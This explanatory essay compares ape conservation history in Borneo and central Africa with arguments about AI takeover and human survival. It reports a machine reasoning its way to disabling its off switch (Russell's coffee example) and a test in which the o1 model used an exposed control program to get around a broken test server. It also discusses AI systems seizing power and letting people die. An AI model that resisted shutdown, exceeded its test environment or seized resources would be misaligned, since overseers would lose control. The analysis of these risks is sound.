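When conservationists began work in the Kinabatangan in 1998, most villagers resisted them. Pollution had damaged the fishery, and much of the forest that had supplied people with food and materials was gone. Villagers saw the proposed wildlife sanctuary as an attempt to close off what was left. Orangutans and elephants raided their crops, and elephants had trampled graves. Many asked why land should go to these animals instead of to them.

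The project won support by hiring local people and reducing crop losses. It employed 40 villagers as research assistants, and 20 of them became honorary wildlife wardens. A local team lent small landowners money for fences, and losses to crop raids around the village of Sukau fell by 80% in five years. In 2005, the government protected 26,000 hectares of forest. Ancrenaz and colleagues, who helped run the project and so had a stake in its success, say most later encroachment came from private companies and other outsiders. They acknowledged that it was too early to measure all the project's effects on wildlife.

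Protecting the mountain gorillas harmed some people more than others. The Batwa had lived by foraging in the Bwindi forest, and they were not the ones who had cleared the land around it for farming. They lost access to the remaining forest when Uganda made it a national park in 1991.

Communities near Uganda's gorillas now receive a share of the tourism revenue, and Baluku credits this with making people less likely to see gorillas as a threat. The Observer's *Gorilla tourism quietly rebuilding communities around Bwindi* (2026) describes steady income, jobs and new infrastructure. These benefits don't necessarily reach the people who lost most. Ancrenaz and colleagues warn that private operators run most ecotourism businesses and that local people often gain little from them.

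### Motives and payment

Tourism revenue gave governments a strong reason to protect mountain gorillas. Nearly 20,000 people visited Rwanda's habituated gorillas in 2008, bringing its park service about $8 million. That was roughly $20,000 for every gorilla on the volcanoes, including those in neighbouring countries. Average yearly spending on orangutans was about $58 million, adjusted for inflation, or well under $1,000 per animal.

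Ancrenaz and colleagues found that in Sabah, making the orangutan a symbol of the state's natural heritage won more support than financial incentives did. On the Virunga volcanoes, conservation organisations paid for staff, and this money mattered most during wars.

Earning this income from tourism also creates risks. A 2026 assessment of gorilla tourism in Uganda and Rwanda found weak enforcement of visitor rules and attempts to herd gorillas towards places convenient for tourists, according to allAfrica's *Gorilla Tourism At Risk As Report Urges Stricter Tracking Rules*. The assessment relied on answers from 250 tourists, tour operators, residents and others, so it does not show how often these problems occur. Visitors can also infect gorillas. *Consequences of Non-Intervention for Infectious Disease in African Great Apes* predicts that human diseases will spread to wild apes more often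 as tourism grows and more people live near parks. On the Virunga volcanoes, 16 habituated gorillas died of respiratory disease during the study by Robbins and colleagues, though nobody knows whether they caught it from people.

Habituation also makes the gorillas more dependent on their guards. An animal that no longer fears people is easier for tourists to visit and vets to treat, but easier for poachers to kill. If the money ran out and the guards left, the habituated groups could be in more danger than gorillas that still run away from people.

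People decided, without any input from the gorillas, which groups to habituate and how much forest to leave, about 455 km² on the Virunga volcanoes and 329 km² at Bwindi. Farms surround both forests, so the growing gorilla population has almost no room to spread. *Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla* reports that encounters between groups, which can kill adult males and infants, have increased up to sixfold in some areas. At Bwindi, people are planting trees near the park to keep residents out of the gorillas' habitat, according to ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park* (2026), but the forest is not expanding.

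### War and mining in eastern Congo

The Virunga mountain gorilla population grew from 320 in 1989 to 380 in 2003, even though war brought armed forces and refugees into and around the parks from the 1990s. Robbins and colleagues attribute this to the custom against eating gorillas and to all sides recognising the animals' economic value. Monitoring also continued for most of the period. Still, people killed 26 habituated gorillas during the study, and militias shot 15 of them.

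The present conflict also seriously threatens protection in Virunga National Park. The rebel group M23 has seized large parts of the park since early 2025, and poaching, deforestation and trafficking have increased, according to the Los Angeles Times. Infobae's *Nace una cría de gorila de montaña en el Parque de Virunga* (2026) reports that armed groups there compete for minerals, charcoal, timber and fish worth millions of dollars.

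Trackers are still working in the park, and on 17 October 2026 they recorded its seventeenth mountain gorilla birth of the year. Infobae reports that the park has a quarter of the world's mountain gorillas. If that is right, and between a quarter and a third of those gorillas are adult females, the birth rate that Robbins and colleagues measured would produce about 17 to 23 infants a year. So the gorillas seem to be breeding normally. But birth counts don't include deaths, and trackers can record births only in groups they can reach.

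Grauer's gorillas have suffered far more from the region's wars. IUCN's 2026 assessment estimates that their population fell by about 60% in some 20 years, to fewer than 7,000, according to Rhein-Zeitung. Plumptre and colleagues had estimated a steeper fall, to 3,800 by 2015. The higher total probably does not reflect a recovery, because growing from 3,800 to nearly 7,000 in 11 years would require an increase of almost 6% a year, faster than that of the mountain gorillas that have daily guards and vets.

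The effects of war varied by place. Rhein-Zeitung reports that gorilla numbers in some parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo stayed fairly stable over the past two decades despite the unrest, and that conservation prevented even greater losses. Armed groups and miners can make patrols impossible in one forest while rangers or local trackers keep working in another.

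## How writers on AI use the comparison with apes

Mountain gorillas have increased since the 1980s, while Grauer's gorillas have lost more than half their number. In both cases the outcome depended mainly on people. Most writers on AI who mention apes use them to argue that AI systems could one day decide what happens to people, as people now largely decide what happens to gorillas. Apes are a poor example of the separate claim that people would die out, because all seven great ape species are still alive.

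### From *Erewhon* to the gorilla problem

The fear that machines could come to rank above people, as people rank above animals, is older than computers, as Russell recounts in *Human Compatible* (2019). Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that banned machines after a civil war. Opponents of the machines had warned that people would gradually sink to the level of animals in comparison with machines. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, mentioned the novel in a 1951 lecture and said that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage.

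In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compares humans beside a more intelligent machine to gorillas beside humans. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, he writes, but humans became dominant because of their brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would similarly depend on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence. Bostrom adds that humans have the advantage of acting first, since they can try to shape the machines they build, while gorillas had no part in designing humans.

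Russell, a computer scientist, gave the comparison its usual name, the gorilla problem. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

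The phrase has since spread to newspapers. In the Taipei Times in 2024, Edoardo Campanella argued that people should care even more about keeping their autonomy than their supremacy. In 2026, the Slovenian newspaper Delo, in *Kako do varne superinteligence*, warned that humanity could soon be in the position of gorillas if nobody solves the problem of controlling superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) open the first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a parable about gods who compete by sponsoring different forms of life. Two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that it has nearly won. The other gods object that hominids have no armour, claws or poison, and that whales have larger brains. The hominid god replies that a brain's design matters too, and that hominids will walk on the Moon within two million years. Like Bostrom's comparison, the parable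 is about how intelligence becomes power.

### Powerless but alive

Animals with no power over their future can do well, like mountain gorillas, or badly, like Grauer's gorillas. If AI systems gained the power over people that people have over gorillas, we could not infer from that alone whether people would die out. According to the publisher's description of Bostrom's book, humanity's survival would depend on the superintelligence's goals.

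People could also lose their supremacy and autonomy, and so fail Russell's test, without dying out. The habituated gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes have grown in number under daily guard, but people chose that arrangement for them. Humans in a similar position might be safe and numerous but unable to change how they live.

Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They expect AI systems to have strange preferences and pursue them to the point of human extinction, without hating people. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

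Many apes have died as a side effect of what people wanted, for example in snares that hunters set for antelope. But none of today's great ape species has yet died out this way. The prediction that everyone would die because of AI therefore needs reasons, drawn from the study of AI, to think that AI systems would take more than people have taken from apes, or care less about what was left.

### The argument in steps

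To get from the history of the apes to a prediction about people, a writer needs something like this argument:

1. Great apes survived alongside people while there was little conflict over land.
2. Apes declined once people wanted their land.
3. AI systems will expand into land, energy and materials that people need.
4. AI systems will have as great an advantage over people as people had over apes, and no stronger reason to hold back.
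5. Therefore, people will decline as AI systems expand.

The evidence from apes is relevant to the first two premises but doesn't support either exactly as written. Apes survived best where there were few people, but hunters could still wipe them out in a forest that nobody wanted to clear.

There is good evidence that apes decline when people take their land, although most of Borneo's recent orangutan losses were in forest that was still standing. Apes can also survive where people want the land, as the Virunga gorillas have with protection.

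Evidence about apes can't show whether AI systems will take over resources that people need, or how large their advantage over people would be. Both depend on how people build the systems and what goals the systems have. Whether the systems would have a stronger reason to hold back than humans have had with apes depends on arguments about care and trade, which are also mostly about AI.

Even if all four premises are true, it follows only that people would decline. Someone who expects extinction has to add the premise that the decline would not stop.

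### LeCun's objection

Russell argues that a machine could come into conflict with people without any hostility or instinct for power. A machine whose objective is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off first, so if it is sufficiently intelligent, it has a reason to disable its off switch. Money, computing power and knowledge would also help with almost any objective, and Russell expects a machine to keep acquiring them without limit.

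A machine could harm people without aiming to take anything they have. In one of Russell's examples, a machine has to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the idea that more intelligent machines would dominate people. In a 2023 post on social media, he argued that intelligence and dominance are separate. The most intelligent people are usually not in charge, he wrote, and many don't want to be. He argued that some people want to dominate others because humans evolved as a social species with hierarchies. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a similar drive, while orangutans are clever but lack it because they are not social. He predicted that engineers will design AI systems to resemble a politician's brilliant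 staff, who are often more intelligent than their boss but don't want the job.

One reply is that LeCun assumes engineers will know how to build a machine that stays subordinate, which his opponents doubt. Some dictators also started out as loyal staff members. Russell's coffee example is a more basic reply, because its machine has no drive to dominate. It resists people only because they could stop it from doing its job.

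The history of the apes supports this second reply. A human drive for dominance explains very little of their decline, so the absence of such a drive in AI systems would not be very reassuring.

Russell's argument also has a gap. A machine that only has to fetch one coffee doesn't obviously need much money or computing power, even if it has reason to stay switched on until it finishes. How far it would expand depends on how demanding its goal is and how much certainty of success it requires. The claim that machines would acquire resources without limit is much more convincing when the goal can always use more of them, such as maximising profit.

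Russell and LeCun agree that people could build AI systems that remain subordinate. LeCun expects engineers to do this in the normal course of their work, while Russell thinks they will fail if they keep giving machines fixed objectives. As Campanella summarises it, Russell proposes making machines permanently uncertain about what people want, so that they defer to people when in doubt.

Obedient machines could still expand in ways that harm other people if their owners told them to. Villagers on the Kinabatangan floodplain lost much of their forest to companies whose workers and machines were under human control. Even if LeCun's objection is correct, it applies only to AI systems that act for themselves.

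### Chimpanzees, leopards and a sample of one

The post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* questions whether greater intelligence leads to power. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and dominate them, but this is a single case. If more intelligent animals generally dominated less intelligent ones, chimpanzees should dominate leopards, which are presumably less intelligent. Yet leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees, and chimpanzees don't control the places where the two live together.

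Citing more species that humans dominate, such as gorillas, orangutans and elephants, doesn't show whether intelligence generally brings this kind of power, because the dominant species is the same each time. To learn that, we would need to compare several dominant species, and there is only one.

The post suggests that humans crossed some threshold that other animals have not. Another threshold may or may not separate humans from future AI systems. Several replies identify the human threshold as culture, the ability to build on what earlier generations learned. On this view, a human who grew up without other people would have little more power than a chimpanzee. One reply quotes the writer David Chapman, who points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Vinding (2020) similarly notes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the great leap in human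 abilities did not come soon after the two lineages split.

The ape record fits this explanation well. Modern humans lived alongside orangutans for tens of thousands of years, but the steepest measured losses of apes came within the last century, after people had acquired guns, chainsaws and logging roads. People's tools, population and trade had grown in that time, while their intelligence had probably changed little.

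The implications for AI are less clear. If culture is something a species either has or lacks, then humans already have it, and AI systems could not open up the same kind of gap. But they could use culture much faster. AI systems learn from a huge body of human writing, and one that acquires a skill can be copied, while a human expert takes decades to train. One reply compares people beside fast AI systems to someone who wakes up for one day a month and soon loses track of what everyone else is doing. Apes also lived alongside people for tens of thousands of years before chainsaws arrived, whereas AI systems would have modern technology from the start.

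Vinding raises a different objection, that people understand far more about any possible AI than chimpanzees understand about people. Chimpanzees understand almost nothing of human politics or science, while humans know the physical laws that a superintelligence would have to obey and can use evolutionary theory and game theory to predict some of its behaviour. This difference means people could see a danger coming and organise against it. But people can understand a stronger party and still be unable to stop it. The Kinabatangan villagers knew what plantation companies were and still lost most of their forest.

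Another reply disputes the assumption that the more intelligent side wins. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, but in most real conflicts, both sides end up worse off if they fight. Biologists use the Hawk–Dove game to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious violence. Two animals want something worth V. If both fight, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C through injury, so each can expect (V − C)/2. If only one is willing to fight, it gets V and the other gets nothing. If neither will fight, each gets V/2 on average.

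Fighters and peaceful animals can coexist when an injury does more harm than the prize is worth. In that case, the stable share of fighters is V/C, where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from an injury. With V = 2 and C = 10, one animal in five is a fighter. In a related game called Chicken, a less intelligent player can win by visibly committing to a course it cannot change, so that a rational opponent has to give way.

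These results hold only if each side can hurt the other. A hunter with a gun risks almost nothing from an orangutan, so C is close to zero for the hunter, who gains by shooting whenever the animal is worth more than the bullet. People could rely on the Hawk–Dove game for protection only while they could still seriously damage AI systems, for instance by cutting off their electricity.

### Which animals are the right comparison?

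People have lived beside many animals besides apes, and a writer's conclusion about AI can depend on which animals they choose for comparison. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks at large mammals. Many of them died out soon after people reached new continents. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside people, lost far fewer. The post treats Africa as a hopeful case, along with dogs, which formed a partnership with people.

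| Comparison | What happened | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Living great apes | Still alive, mostly declining | Leaves out lineages that vanished |
| Other human species | All gone | Climate and interbreeding may explain many of the losses |
| Large mammals outside Africa | Many died out after people arrived | Could not plan or negotiate |
| Large mammals in Africa | Fewer extinctions | Had a very long time to adapt |
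| Dogs | Numerous, under human control | People bred them to be useful |
| Ants | Abundant | Small and quick to breed |

Africa offers limited hope because its animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt while people slowly became better hunters. People might have only decades to adapt to AI systems, although they can do so by changing laws and technology instead of waiting for natural selection.

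Ants are another popular comparison. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, Stock finds it plausible that people could seem like ants to superintelligent machines within 200 years. The machines might then dispose of people without meaning to, much as people destroy a hornets' nest, though Stock does not expect this to happen. Ants are a poor example of extinction, since people destroy their nests all the time and they remain abundant. Neither ants nor apes are a close match for humans, who breed slowly, as apes do, but number more than eight billion and live almost everywhere.

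In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer uses ants to raise a different problem, arguing that people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it wanted to follow them. An animal comparison that suits one problem may therefore not suit another.

This choice matters to forecasters because some of them start from a base rate, such as the share of species that humans have driven extinct, and then adjust it for what is special about AI. Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum have disagreed about whether other human species should count towards that rate. Those species are arguably a closer match than mammoths or lions, because they needed much the same resources as *Homo sapiens*, and AI systems may compete with people more directly than people compete with elephants. But a changing climate may have caused most of their extinctions,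 and some of them partly merged with our species by interbreeding.

The rate at which *Homo sapiens* wiped out other species in its genus depends heavily on which species and extinctions are counted. If there were 18 other *Homo* species and *Homo sapiens* wiped out only the Neanderthals, the base rate is 1 in 18, or about 6%. But many of the 18 had died out before *Homo sapiens* existed. If only five were left by then, the same single extinction gives a rate of 20%. If *Homo sapiens* caused all five extinctions, the rate is 100%. There are too few fossils to tell which of these figures is closest.

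### Counting only the survivors

A comparison that starts with the living great apes has survivorship bias, because it leaves out every lineage that died out. Suppose 20 lineages of apes and other human relatives once lived alongside modern humans, and seven are left. Someone who studied only those seven would calculate a survival rate of 100%, when the true rate is 35%.

The bias also affects explanations of why some lineages survived. Even if the seven survivors all live in forests, that doesn't show that forests protected them, because some of the 13 lost lineages may have lived in forests too, as many of the vanished orangutans of mainland Asia did. Researchers would have to compare the survivors with the lineages that disappeared to learn whether living in a forest improved their chances.

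One reply to the post on extinctions applies this to humans. Perhaps a dozen species of upright, social apes have lived in the last several million years, and *Homo sapiens* is the only one left, yet people tend to assume that their own long success will continue. The reply attributes all the other extinctions to our species and its ancestors, and predicts that humans will go extinct too if AI becomes an ecological competitor.

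Counting every vanished lineage as a victim of competition makes coexistence look harder than it was, while leaving them all out makes it look easier. A fair count would need a list of every ape and human population that modern humans met, with the cause of each disappearance, but many of those populations have probably left no trace.

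## Could humans keep a protected niche? Separation, care and trade

A stronger party might leave a weaker one a protected niche because it doesn't want what the weaker party uses, because it cares about the weaker party, or because it gains from trading with it. Apes have benefited mainly from the first two, in remote forest that people did not want and in parks where people guard them. Humans can rely much less on separation, because they occupy the land that an expanding AI economy would probably want first. AI systems that cared about people could keep some of them alive using very few of their resources, but nobody knows whether AI systems would care. Unlike apes, humans can also trade, but trade does not guarantee them enough to live on.

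### Separation

The best argument for separation is that AI systems would need little of what people need. They don't eat or breathe, and they could run in deserts or in space. Competitive exclusion applies only when the same resource limits both sides. Fighting can also take more effort than it is worth. People could probably kill most of the jellyfish along a popular beach, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. Greater capability would make it easier for AI systems to kill people, but also easier to avoid them, so we can't predict from capability alone which they would choose.

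People and AI systems both need energy, metals and land, and a hectare covered with solar panels or servers can't also grow wheat. Orangutans lasted longest in places that people used little. Humans, however, occupy the river plains, the coasts and the best farmland, and an AI economy would also start there because that's where the power stations, ports and factories are.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, disputes the expectation that AI systems would leave Earth alone because the rest of the Solar System is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so AI systems that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of their energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to Bernard Arnault giving away $77, the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily give a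 stranger that amount, but he would do so only if he wanted to.

Being small does little on its own to protect a refuge. Borneo's swamps, for example, were a tiny part of the world's land, but people still went into them once the timber was worth taking.

*But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about an AI system that is completely indifferent to people. Such a system could get energy from both the Sun and Earth's plants and animals, as long as each yielded more energy than it took to collect. The post gives an estimate, made from memory, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. If that is right, burning all life on Earth would gain only about ten days' worth of sunlight, which would matter mainly to a system in a great hurry. But Earth would freeze anyway if the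 system took all the sunlight.

These arguments assume that at least some AI systems would keep seeking more energy, but a system might settle for a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI withdrew to the woods with a solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. He also argues that training AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. His example is a security test of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the server failed to start. It searched the network, found a control program that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed the text.

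This is good evidence that the model persists at a task, but weak evidence that it seeks unlimited resources. It had to get one piece of text and took one extra server to do so. An AI system with a limited task might stop when it finished, though its owners would have good reason to give it another.

Apes also had the advantage of being unable to build anything that threatens human control. People who had built one superintelligence could build a second, and *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that the first might kill them to prevent this. One reply is that the AI could guard people instead, since several AI guards per person would not use much energy compared with the person's own body. People might survive that way, but permanent surveillance would leave them with little separation from the AI.

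### Rivalry among AI systems

Several competing AI systems might be safer for people than one. As long as no system could defeat all the others, each would have some reason to make deals and keep to shared rules, and people could be useful allies.

Human conflicts have had mixed effects on apes. Fear of head-hunters may have protected orangutans by keeping other hunters out of Borneo's forests. The mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes increased in number during a war in which all sides recognised the animals' economic value, but Grauer's gorillas suffered badly in the same region. Conflict therefore seems to help apes when it keeps the opposing groups out of an area or when all sides want the animals alive.

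According to a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for humans to die after an AI takeover. Suppose an AI economy doubles in size every month, and keeping people alive would delay that growth by a month. If a system had no rivals, it would just reach the same size a month later. But if two systems started equal and only one waited, it would end up half the size of the other and might lose a war. Both might therefore let people die, even if both would prefer to save them.

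The two systems could avoid this by agreeing to wait, provided each could check that the other kept the agreement. The post's author doubts there would be long fights over resources, because a single AI system could probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. That would end the race but leave nobody able to restrain the winner.

### Care and the billionth argument

Commenters on *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, have debated whether humans' treatment of monkeys and apes suggests that AI would care enough to preserve humans. One commenter wrote that people never set out to destroy the habitats of monkeys and apes, but had other uses for the land and took nearly all of it before making much effort at conservation. Another replied that people still spend more than a billionth of their resources on monkeys, and that a billionth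 of an AI civilisation's resources could easily be enough to prevent human extinction.

The arithmetic is right. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, and a billionth of that is $100,000. Spending on orangutans alone has averaged about $58 million a year, or about 580 billionths of that output.

But orangutans kept declining despite that spending, and $100,000 would protect very few apes. Split among the Virunga parks' field staff, who number at least 225, it would pay each person at most about $440 for the year.

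The argument is therefore about preventing extinction, which is much easier than preventing decline. If the human population fell by 80%, as the western chimpanzee population did, 1.6 billion of today's eight billion people would be left. That would be by far the worst disaster in human history, even though humanity would not be close to extinction.

The commenter who made the billionth argument accepted that such an outcome would be very bad. He estimated about a 40% chance that AI systems would care just enough to prevent human extinction, and thought trade might save people in some other cases. His opponent replied that AI systems might treat people less kindly than people treat monkeys. He added that survival under another species' control was a poor thing to hope for, since wolves 20,000 years ago would not have chosen to become dogs.

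The value of a billionth also depends on how rich the AI systems are. A billionth of an economy the size of today's would give each person about a thousandth of a cent a year. For that share to give everyone $1,000 a year, the economy would have to be 80 million times larger, which would take about 26 doublings. But a billionth of the Sun's output is roughly twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI civilisation that always spent a billionth of its income on people could keep them comfortably once it was enormous, but people would first have to survive the period when that share was too small to support them.

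### The cost of a short delay

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a fuller defence of care that partly avoids this problem. It considers what would happen if AI systems seized nearly all power against their developers' intentions. Their industrial expansion would kill everyone, for example by boiling the oceans, unless they had a reason to prevent those deaths. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

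A system that planned to spread through space over billions of years would lose very little from a delay of this kind. If it would lose everything by waiting ten billion years, and the losses built up evenly, a one-year delay would lose it one ten-billionth of what it could eventually have. A patient system might therefore devote far more than a billionth of its early resources to people, because it would compare that loss with everything it expected to own later.

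Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives several reasons why AI systems that care slightly about people might still fail to protect them. An impatient system could be unwilling to wait even a month, and competing systems might be unable to agree to wait. A system might also never get around to helping, as human organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities unrelated to their other work.

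The estimates in the notes all assume that AI systems take over, and the notes describe the topic as very speculative. They put the chance that AI systems would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that a slight reason would not be enough at about 20%. The chance that AI systems would have such a reason and that it would be enough is therefore 68% (0.85 × 0.8), which the notes round to 70%. After adding other dangers, including deaths during the takeover, the notes estimate a 25% chance of human extinction and expect about half of all people to die.

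One reply to Redwood Research accepts much of this reasoning but puts the chance of even slight care at no more than 10–15%. With the midpoint of that range, 12.5%, in place of 85%, the chance that slight care saves people falls from 68% to 10%. Almost all of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI systems would care at all.

Those who expect an AI system to care somewhat about people point out that people would have created it and that it would have learned a great deal about them, so they would not be a random object to it. If its preferences formed in a messy way, they might easily include some concern for people. Other powerful beings, such as aliens, might also pay an AI system to keep people alive, though it is hard to rely much on that possibility.

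The reply argues that if developers could make a system care about people as they really are, it probably would not have taken over. A system that had only partly learned to do so might be satisfied with crudely simulated people who praised its work. *But why would the AI kill us?* raises a similar concern that an AI system that valued something like humans might change humans drastically, just as people who wanted to preserve nature might change it drastically to end the suffering of wild animals.

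The ways of keeping humans alive that take the fewest resources would not preserve the human niche. Redwood Research notes that AI systems could keep people in a shelter while destroying the rest of the living world. They could also scan people's brains and run the copies on computers, perhaps using a trillionth of the AI systems' resources. Preserving Earth would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. If AI systems had a slight preference for keeping people alive, any of these outcomes could follow, and people might have no say in which.

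### Would AI systems identify with people?

The post *Are We Their Chimps?* is more optimistic about care. It predicts that a sufficiently capable AI system with broad knowledge would recognise humans as its precursors and identify with them, somewhat as humans identify with chimpanzees. Shared memories would strengthen this identification. The post also expects intelligent systems to develop an instinct for self-preservation, which would extend to the humans they identify with. It adds that people would still have to design the systems carefully.

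A commenter replied that chimpanzees don't have many rights. The author gave Jane Goodall, who studied chimpanzees and campaigned for them, as an example of a capable mind that cared. Another reply pointed out that intelligence was not what made Goodall unusual, and that top mathematicians do not consistently become conservationists. The author answered that people have limited attention and must choose what to care about, while a superintelligence could care about far more things.

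This answer is reasonable when helping takes only attention. But people would also have had to give up land to spare the apes, and greater mental capacity would not remove that conflict.

Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives, so they should have benefited most if kinship led to protection. But western chimpanzees declined steeply after 1990, when Goodall was already famous and the kinship was well known. Protection that helped apes often came about for other reasons, such as religious bans on eating them or tourism revenue.

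Critics of the post also doubt the comparison. Humans descended from earlier apes, whereas AI systems are being built by people. One commenter suggested that today's language models would be to a superintelligence what chimpanzees are to humans, and that people would be more like its gods. Humans have often disobeyed their own gods. Another pointed out that people identify strongly with one another and still can't be relied on to keep one another alive. The post describes one way care could develop, but gives little reason to expect that it will.

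### How comparative advantage works

Apes can't negotiate with people. Gorilla tourism brings in a lot of money, but people collect it and decide how to spend it. Humans, by contrast, could negotiate with AI systems, sell them goods and labor, and refuse to cooperate if the terms were bad.

Economists have a good reason to think that even a much less productive party can gain from trade. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both benefit if each does more of the work at which it is relatively better, even if one of them is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two invented countries that both want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

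| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To obtain 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To obtain 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both products faster, but its advantage is greater in buns. With trade, it makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns. Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Both end up with 30 of each, and both have worked less than they would have without trade.

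The deal works because Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it needs to make one hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both countries gain at any exchange rate between those figures, such as the two buns per hotdog in the example.

Suppose Freedonia is an AI economy that works 1,000 times faster at both tasks. Sylvania still saves five hours from the same deal, but Freedonia saves only 3.6 seconds. If it takes Freedonia longer than that to arrange the deal and check the hotdogs, it is better off making everything itself. Comparative advantage leaves out the time spent arranging and checking trades, which could be important when one side is so much faster than the other.

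### Why trade may not pay for food and land

Even if trade continues, it might not give people enough to live on. A Sylvanian who works ten hours makes ten hotdogs, worth at most 22.5 buns to Freedonia. Suppose each worker needs a plot of land to live and work on, and the AI economy could use the same plot to make 1,000 buns a day. It could pay several hundred buns a day in rent, far more than the worker earns. The Sylvanians would then have nowhere to make hotdogs, even though Sylvania would still have a comparative advantage in them.

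*On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that the problem comes from confusing two questions. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task to produce the most, but not what anyone will be paid. The post notes that 78% of people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet, even though they can trade with richer countries. It also reports that the number of horses has fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890 and by 90% in Europe. Most horses left in rich countries are kept because people enjoy them.

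Sources disagree about whether comparative advantage applies to AI, but they reach much the same practical conclusion, that it may offer workers little protection. A comment on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* says that the principle holds for AI tools with narrow abilities, but not for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do whole jobs far more cheaply than any person. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that it almost always holds in theory but matters little if the wage can fall to nearly zero.

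Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that human wages could fall below what a person needs to stay alive. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* says this could happen if AI could replace people perfectly and cost less to run, because it would then be profitable to take the resources that keep a person alive and use them for more AI. The reply was that perfect replacement is a very big assumption. As long as production depends on some tasks that only people can do, workers could remain scarce and well paid. Customers may also prefer human athletes, entertainers or companions, but there may not be enough of these jobs for everyone.

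Forecasts for the next few years are much less drastic. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32% higher by 2030, while wages in jobs that mainly involve thinking are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would. The lower wages would hurt many workers but would still be far above starvation level.

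People can also have income without working. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, partly because they would earn money from investments. In the example above, a Sylvanian who owned the plot could rent it out for far more than a day's wages. Those who owned nothing would need a share of the profits through taxes, pensions or other means.

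The strongest defence of the trade route is probably that people already own almost everything an AI economy would need at first. Apes had no property that people recognised. But ownership protects people only if AI systems, or the people who control them, respect it. Yudkowsky compares this to the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but Europeans often valued the land more than the trade. Trade protects humans only if taking their property is less worthwhile than buying or renting it, or if someone enforces their rights.

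### Designing the stronger party

Bostrom points out that people can try to shape the AI systems that might surpass them, a chance gorillas never had with humans. According to *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk*, earlier animals could have prevented factory farming and much deforestation if they had been able to stop humans from becoming so intelligent or make sure that humans valued animal welfare. People can still limit how intelligent AI becomes or make sure that it values human welfare.

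Conitzer asks what would happen if the weaker party got to shape the stronger one. He imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans to do what ants want, as ants understand it. He tells the story in seven short memoirs by these humans, each under a different form of alignment.

In the first memoir, humans help ants by building bridges and killing anteaters, but never study anything else. When a disease breaks out, they don't know what to do, and many colonies collapse. In the second, humans have more freedom, and their satisfaction comes from killing anteaters that threaten ants. So they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies to kill them there, and some of the anteaters eat ants before the humans kill them.

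In the next three memoirs, humans know more but are restricted in how they may use that knowledge. In one, they identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but their instructions still cover only bridges and predators. In another, they may only give the ants information, and no ant can understand an explanation of infectious disease. In the fifth, they may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They can turn an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug.

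The sixth memoir comes closest to describing a protected niche. Humans treat the anthill as sacred and spread through the galaxy to protect it from disease, volcanoes and meteorites. The ants are safe, but they can never leave Earth or change how they live, even if they would have wanted to. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. The council decides to send some of the ants travelling at nearly the speed of light.

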